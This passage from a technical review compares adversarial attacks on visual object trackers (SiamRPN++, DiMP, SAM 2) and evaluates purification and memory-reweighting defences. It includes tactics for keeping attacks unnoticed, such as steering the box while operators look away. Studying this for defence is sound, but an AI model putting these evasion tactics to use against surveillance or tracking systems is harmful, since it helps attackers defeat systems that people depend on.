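A template-only attack changes at most one frame, but can change it strongly. Chen's attack can change each colour value by up to 16 brightness levels, which adds up to about 770,000 levels over a 127×127 template. Against SiamRPN, SPARK changes each value by only 1.04 on average, but it alters 999 frames of a 1,000-frame video. If that average refers to a 255×255 search region, SPARK's changes add up to about 200 million levels, or 260 times that maximum. Each frame SPARK alters still looks closer to its original than the altered template does.

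Visibility also depends on when the attacker makes the change. If the attacker alters the first frame before the user draws the box, the user may study that frame for several seconds. If the attacker alters the template inside the software after the selection, nobody may ever see the change. But some systems store the template, and an investigator can examine one stored image more easily than 999 search regions.

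Few papers measure visibility in a comparable way. FAN's altered frames had an average structural similarity of 0.93 to the originals on OTB100 and 0.97 on VOT2018, and 0.92 when it steered the tracker. The fake-target attack on SiamFC++ changed the images much more by the same measure. For Chen's 2020 attack, there is only a bound on the size of the change. None of these numbers measures whether a person would notice the changes, because structural similarity compares an altered frame with the original, which a viewer doesn't have.

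Raising the perturbation bound does not always strengthen a per-frame attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked TransT on the UAV123 drone videos with bounds of 2.55, 5.1, 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8. Under SPARK, the tracker's scores were the same at all five bounds. Under RTAA, they were the same from 10.2 upwards, while smaller bounds weakened the attack. The researchers suggest that adding perturbations from earlier frames makes these attacks less sensitive to the bound.

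Step size is another possible explanation. Both attacks took ten steps per frame, and each step changed a colour value by 1 in RTAA and 0.3 in SPARK. The total change per frame is therefore at most about 10 levels in RTAA and 3 in SPARK, and a bound far above that has no effect. This is consistent with the point at which RTAA stops improving.

The bound also does not seem to have capped the total change. In one video attacked with SPARK, seven search regions had a structural similarity below 50% even at the smallest bound, with an average of 37%. By the standard formula, pixel changes of at most 2.55 can lower the similarity of an image of ordinary brightness only to about 90%, so these regions must have changed by more. The SPARK pseudocode given by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues clips the current frame's correction and adds the sum of earlier corrections to it. The number of regions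 below 50% rose from 7 at the smallest bound to 14 at the largest, but the attack did no more damage on UAV123.

The result therefore applies to one setting of these two attacks, and the size of a perturbation can still matter. In the same study, raising the noise limit of IoU Attack from 8,000 to 12,000 increased ROMTrack's loss of success score from 4.1% to 8.8%. Nakka and Salzmann's reused perturbation also did more damage at a bound of 16 than at 8. For an attacker using SPARK or RTAA, a higher bound may only make the attack easier to see.

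### How noticeable the failure is

An operator may notice that the tracker has failed without seeing any altered pixels. DiMP reports "not found" and stops moving its box when its confidence is too low. Chen's 2021 generator reduced the share of OTB100 frames in which DiMP reported a target from 97.5% to zero. After an attack on its prompted frame, SAM 2 also mostly reported that the target was absent. A Siamese tracker always draws a box, so an operator can detect its failure only by comparing the box with the scene.

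Template-only attacks work best when they make the tracker fail early, just after the operator has chosen the target and is probably still watching. The operator can then redraw the box, which gives the tracker a new template and ends the attack, whereas a per-frame attacker can wait until nobody is watching.

Steering is harder to notice than simple failure because the bounding box keeps moving smoothly and may settle on a plausible object. Chen and colleagues argue that the system's owner may not realise what has happened. But reliable steering requires changes in later frames.

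The delay from a slow attack can also reveal it. Liang and colleagues, who published an attack on drone trackers in 2026 (and are not the group that proposed FAN), argue that the time needed for online optimisation heavily compromises stealth in high-speed tracking. SPARK would halve the frame rate of a 30 frames-per-second stream, and an operator could notice this even if the changes to each frame were invisible.

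### What remains when the pixel changes stop

A template-only attacker stops after one frame, so every evaluation result for the attack measures persistence. When a per-frame attacker stops, a tracker with a fixed template computes correct matching scores again from the next frame, and only the position of its box is still wrong. A short-term tracker then recovers only if the target is still inside its search region.

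An attacker with less than a second of access might do lasting damage to a short-term tracker without touching its template. Chen's 2021 steering generator learned to move the box by up to 16 pixels per frame, and the search region extends about 127 pixels from its centre. Eight successful shifts in the same direction, which take about a quarter of a second of video, would put the centre of a stationary target just outside the search region. This is an ideal case, but in an example that Chen and colleagues show, the untargeted version made SiamRPN++ fail within 20 frames.

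Long-term trackers can recover more easily because they search more widely. Even while IoU Attack continued, LTMU lost only 15% of its F1 score on the long videos in VOT2018-LT (from 0.691 to 0.589), compared with 27.5% for SiamRPN++. If the attack stopped, LTMU could still use a clean first view of the target in its wider search, which a template-only attack would take away. Tests on the long-term version of SiamRPN++ only weakly supported that advantage.

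A per-frame attack can also keep affecting a tracker after the last altered frame if the tracker updates its reference, because the tracker has stored altered crops. In Chen and colleagues' filmed example, DiMP gradually adapted to the patch and focused on it instead of the target.

### The four criteria side by side

| Criterion | Template-only | Reused perturbation | Per-frame | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
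| Cost | Under 3 ms with a generator, or up to 100 gradient steps, once per video | 8 ms once, then one addition per frame | 2.25 to 10 ms per frame with a generator, 62 ms with SPARK | Matched for generators: Nakka and Salzmann timed all three kinds on SiamRPN++ and OTB100 |
| Access | The first frame and the chosen box, at initialisation | Every later frame and the position of the crop; a fixed pattern needs no template | Every frame from any starting point, plus weights, repeated tracker runs or a trained generator | Partly measured: SPARK with and without the template or the tracker's last box |
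| Visibility | One altered frame, with changes of up to 16 in Chen's attack | Every later frame, with the same pattern and changes of up to 8 or 16 | Every attacked frame; similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 for FAN | Not matched: different measures, trackers and bounds |
| Persistence | Lasts until the tracker gets a sound reference | The box may stay displaced, but the template is clean | As for a reused perturbation; a tracker that refreshes may also keep altered crops | Measured for template-only attacks; inferred for the other two |

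Nakka and Salzmann's experiments are the closest to a fair test because they compare the three kinds of attack on the same tracker and videos, with the same bounds. But the attacks did not use the same losses, and the template-only one was the weak Cooling-Shrinking version. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how much computation each kind of attack needs, but weaker evidence of which kind could do the most damage.

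No such test exists for persistence. It would run a template-only attack and a per-frame attack on the same tracker, stop the per-frame attack after, say, 10, 30 or 100 frames, and measure overlap in each later frame. For a short-term tracker, the two overlap curves might look alike once the target has left the search region. A long-term tracker should recover more often after the per-frame attack if a clean template helps as much as the reasoning above suggests.

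## Protecting the first frame

A defender against a template-only attack has to clean only one image, and so can use methods too slow for per-frame attacks, where every search region must be cleaned before the next frame arrives. One such method is DiffPure, developed for image classification, which adds random noise to an image and then recovers a clean version with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, tried it on the search regions of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. (They are not the Chen group that devised the 2020 template-only attack.) DiffPure took 146 milliseconds per image with one denoising step and 3,391 with fifty. With fifty steps, cleaning every search region in an average OTB100 video of 590 frames would take 33 minutes, while cleaning only the template would take 3.4 seconds.

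The extra time may improve precision only slightly, however. Against the Cooling-Shrinking attack, one denoising step raised precision on OTB100 from 47.2% to 83.5%, and fifty steps raised it to 84.3%. Against RTAA, one step raised it from 32.7% to 52.3%, and fifty steps raised it to 54.2%. These tests used altered search regions, and nobody seems to have tried DiffPure on an altered template.

The bigger difficulty is that the tracker has no earlier view of the target that it can trust. In frame 50 a defender can compare the image with the template and earlier frames, but in the first frame neither exists. Chen, Ren and colleagues' defence, LRR, needs both. It rebuilds each search region from the current frame and the few before it, guided by the target's category. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, picks that category from a list by finding the best fit for the template. Under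 four attacks on incoming frames, LRR kept SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 between 85.3% and 89.4%, compared with 91.4% for the undefended tracker on clean video.

Against a template-only attack, LRR would rebuild search regions that were already clean and leave the altered template in place. The altered template could also cause CLIP to choose the wrong category, though this is probably the smaller problem. A perturbation computed against a tracker may not fool CLIP, and removing the text guidance lowered LRR's precision under attack by only 0.8 to 3.4 points.

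### Subtracting an estimated perturbation

Jia and colleagues published a defence alongside their RTAA attack. In each frame, it essentially runs the attack in reverse.

1. Take the box predicted in the previous frame as correct, and label the candidate boxes accordingly.
2. Compute the gradient r that the attack would use to make the tracker prefer the reversed labels.
3. Move the pixels a small step the other way, and repeat: I_{m+1} = I_m − Trunc(β·r).
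4. Begin the next frame by subtracting a scaled copy of the perturbation estimated in this one.

I_m is the image after m steps, β sets the step size, and Trunc caps the change to each value. On VOT2018, the defence raised DaSiamRPN's expected average overlap under attack from 0.097 to 0.195, about half the clean score of 0.380. The OTB100 result is harder to trust, because the defended tracker's success score of 0.721 under attack is above its clean score of 0.655. The 0.721 may be a precision figure printed by mistake.

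Jia and colleagues did not test the defence on a corrupted template. Their algorithm starts at frame 2, and for DaSiamRPN they computed gradients only for the search region in both the attack and the defence. RT-MDNet, the other tracker they tested, also had a clean first frame.

We can still roughly predict how the defence would handle a template-only attack. In frame 2 the "previous box" is the one the user drew, so the defence would adjust the clean search region until the altered template matched it in the right place. That might keep the tracker on the target for a while. But once the box slipped, the defence would use the wrong position as its reference and adjust the pixels to favour it, because it relies on the tracker's own output, which the altered template has already corrupted.

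A later test also casts doubt on the defence in its original setting. Chen, Ren and colleagues ran the official code on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The table gives precision on OTB100 in per cent.

| Attack | Without defence | With Jia's defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 72.0 |
| RTAA | 32.7 | 76.5 |
| IoU Attack | 75.9 | 56.1 |
| Cooling-Shrinking | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| SPARK | 69.8 | 60.6 |

The defence helped only against RTAA, the attack it mirrors. Jia and colleagues reported slight gains on clean video for their own trackers, but a competing group chose SiamRPN++ for this test, and the code's settings may not suit that tracker. Still, template-only attacks use different losses from RTAA, so there is little reason to expect the defence to work against them.

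### A filter for the template

AADN, described in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, seems to be the only purification method with published template-only results. It is a U-Net that filters an image before the tracker receives it, with separate versions for the template and the search region. The tracker's weights stay fixed during training. Each training step adds random noise of up to 2.5 levels to a clean image, then changes every colour value by another 2.5 levels in the direction that most increases the tracker's ordinary loss. The step then updates the filter's weights to reduce that loss on the altered image.

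The filter uses other images, from two large public datasets, to learn which small changes harm the tracker, so it doesn't need a clean first frame of the target.

The table gives the results for SiamRPN++ with the filter applied only to the template. The DFA attack makes the features of the target and background more alike. For the last column, the attacker retrained the attack on the filter and tracker combined.

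| Benchmark and score | Attack | Clean | Attacked | With filter | With filter, attack retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100, success | Cooling-Shrinking | 0.695 | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| OTB100, success | DFA | 0.695 | 0.467 | 0.612 | 0.606 |
| LaSOT, success | Cooling-Shrinking | 0.496 | 0.393 | 0.489 | 0.471 |
| LaSOT, success | DFA | 0.496 | 0.369 | 0.477 | 0.444 |
| VOT2018, expected average overlap | Cooling-Shrinking | 0.352 | 0.123 | 0.279 | 0.241 |
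| VOT2018, expected average overlap | DFA | 0.352 | 0.139 | 0.288 | 0.268 |

The paper's row labels show where the filter is applied but not what the attacker altered. But the undefended score of 0.527 is exactly what *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* reports for its template-only attack, so the attacker presumably did not alter the search regions.

On OTB100, filtering the template restored 82% of the success score that the Cooling-Shrinking attack had removed, and 73% after the attacker retrained. When the same kind of attack altered the search regions, filtering those restored 61%, and 32% after retraining. Cleaning the template also does less harm when there is no attack. It changed the clean success score from 0.695 to 0.672 on OTB100 and from 0.496 to 0.501 on LaSOT, while cleaning every search region lowered the scores to 0.640 and 0.432. The template filter added a measured 0.27 milliseconds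 per frame, compared with 4.94 for the search-region filter.

These results are encouraging, but the attacks were weak. Both attacks in the table left the tracker with at least two thirds of its success score on OTB100. Chen's gradient steps, at a bound of 16, left the same tracker with little more than a third, while the filter was trained on images that differ from clean ones by at most 5 levels. Since the filter is also a network, an attacker with its weights could run the same optimisation through the filter and tracker together. Nobody seems to have tried this. The paper tests only the search-region version of the filter on other trackers without retraining.

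### Two defences for SAM 2

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two defences against DistractAttack on SAM 2.1-L. One makes the image encoder less sensitive to perturbations, and the other changes how much the tracker relies on each stored memory. Neither cleans the image. They reran the attack from scratch against each defended model, so the scores reflect an attacker who knows about the defence.

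Robust-SAM retrains a small part of the encoder on attacked images. A weight matrix W factors into

W = U P Vᵀ

where U and V hold directions and the diagonal matrix P holds the singular values, which set how strongly the network amplifies its input along each direction. Robust-SAM keeps U and V and retrains only P, here for the convolutional weights in the last block of the encoder. Gebremedhin and colleagues trained it for 15 epochs on attacked frames from 5,000 videos. They made one model for each setting, with the same perturbation bound as in the test.

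The memory defence takes an idea from SAM2Long and needs no training. It sorts the memories by the model's confidence that the target was present and multiplies the keys of the ith memory, counting from the least confident, by

w_i = 0.75 + 0.5 · (i − 1)/N

where N + 1 is the number of memories. With seven memories the weights run from 0.75 through 1 to 1.25, so the tracker draws more on confident memories when it computes attention.

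The table gives tracking quality Q for both settings, and the drift and not-reported rates for the prompted-frame attack.

| Defence | Q, prompted frame only | Drift rate | Not-reported rate | Q, shared perturbation in all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.836 |
| None | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% | 0.420 |
| Memory reweighting | 0.101 | 10.6% | 60.2% | 0.476 |
| Robust-SAM | 0.129 | 3.5% | 54.5% | 0.515 |
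| Both | 0.133 | 4.5% | 55.5% | 0.532 |

Together the defences recover 27% of the quality lost to the shared perturbation, but only 7.5% of the quality lost to the prompted-frame attack. With Robust-SAM, the predicted box touches the target in 42% of the frames where the target is visible, up from 25%, but Q rises by only 0.053, so most of those boxes must fit badly.

The reweighting rule is weak against a first-frame attack. In frame 1 the bank holds only the altered memory, so there is nothing to reweight. If the model then keeps predicting that the target is absent, the recent memories all have low confidence. The prompted frame, where the user has just marked the target, may well have the highest confidence, and the rule would then give the altered memory the largest weight. The weights also depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so the highest-scoring of seven memories gets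 a weight of 1.25 even if all seven scores are low.

Robust-SAM's poor result may be partly because the attacked images it trained on came from CPA, an attack designed for single images. When CPA altered only the prompted frame, it lowered SAM 2's Q from 0.836 to 0.791, so the encoder learned to resist perturbations that barely affect tracking. Training on DistractAttack's own perturbations might protect it better but would take more computation, since each one requires following the tracker through several frames. Gebremedhin and colleagues did not try this. Their defence table gives a clean score only for the undefended model, so Robust-SAM's effect on tracking in clean video is unknown.

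### Using the frames after the first

A template-only attacker leaves the second frame clean, and trackers that refresh their template sometimes benefit from this by accident. A defender could use the clean frames deliberately, either by re-initialising the tracker from a later frame or by checking whether several early templates are consistent. No published work seems to test either defence against a template-only attack. The VOT restarts come closest, but they rely on the benchmark to supply the true box, which a deployed tracker doesn't have.

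The defender could re-initialise the tracker without the altered template by cropping frame 2 at the coordinates of the box that the user drew in frame 1. If a target 100 pixels wide moves 5 pixels per frame, this crop is off by 5% of the target's width. An attacker who expects this would alter frame 2 as well, so the defender could instead pick a frame at random from frames 2 to 6. An attacker who altered frame 1 and one of those five would then succeed only one time in five. But by frame 6 the crop is off by a quarter of the target's width, so the defender can't wait much longer without another way to follow the target.

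Agreement between templates would work on the features. In the two-feature example, the altered template has features (2, 2.5). Suppose that crops from frames 2 and 3 give (3, 1) and (2.9, 1.1). The cosine similarity is 0.999 between the two later crops but only 0.84 between the first template and the crop from frame 2, so the first template stands out. The defender can then discard it, or combine all three so that one outlier has little influence:

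| Combined template | Features | Target score | Look-alike score | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | (2.63, 1.53) | 9.4 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Median of each feature | (2.9, 1.1) | 9.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

The median almost restores the clean lead of 4. In real video the threshold would be harder to set, because a hand passing in front of the target or a blurred first frame would also make one template differ from the rest. An attacker could also add a penalty that keeps the altered features close to the clean ones, though this would make the attack somewhat less damaging.

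For SAM 2, the equivalent would be to ask the user to mark the target again a few frames later. SAM 2 accepts prompts in more than one frame, so the second prompt would give the memory bank another lasting reference, with clean features. The altered memory would stay in the bank unless the tracker compared the two references and dropped one, and with only two it could not tell which to drop. A third reference would show which to drop, provided the attacker had altered only one. An attacker who can add the same perturbation to all the early frames could make the references agree, and the comparison would not reveal the attack.
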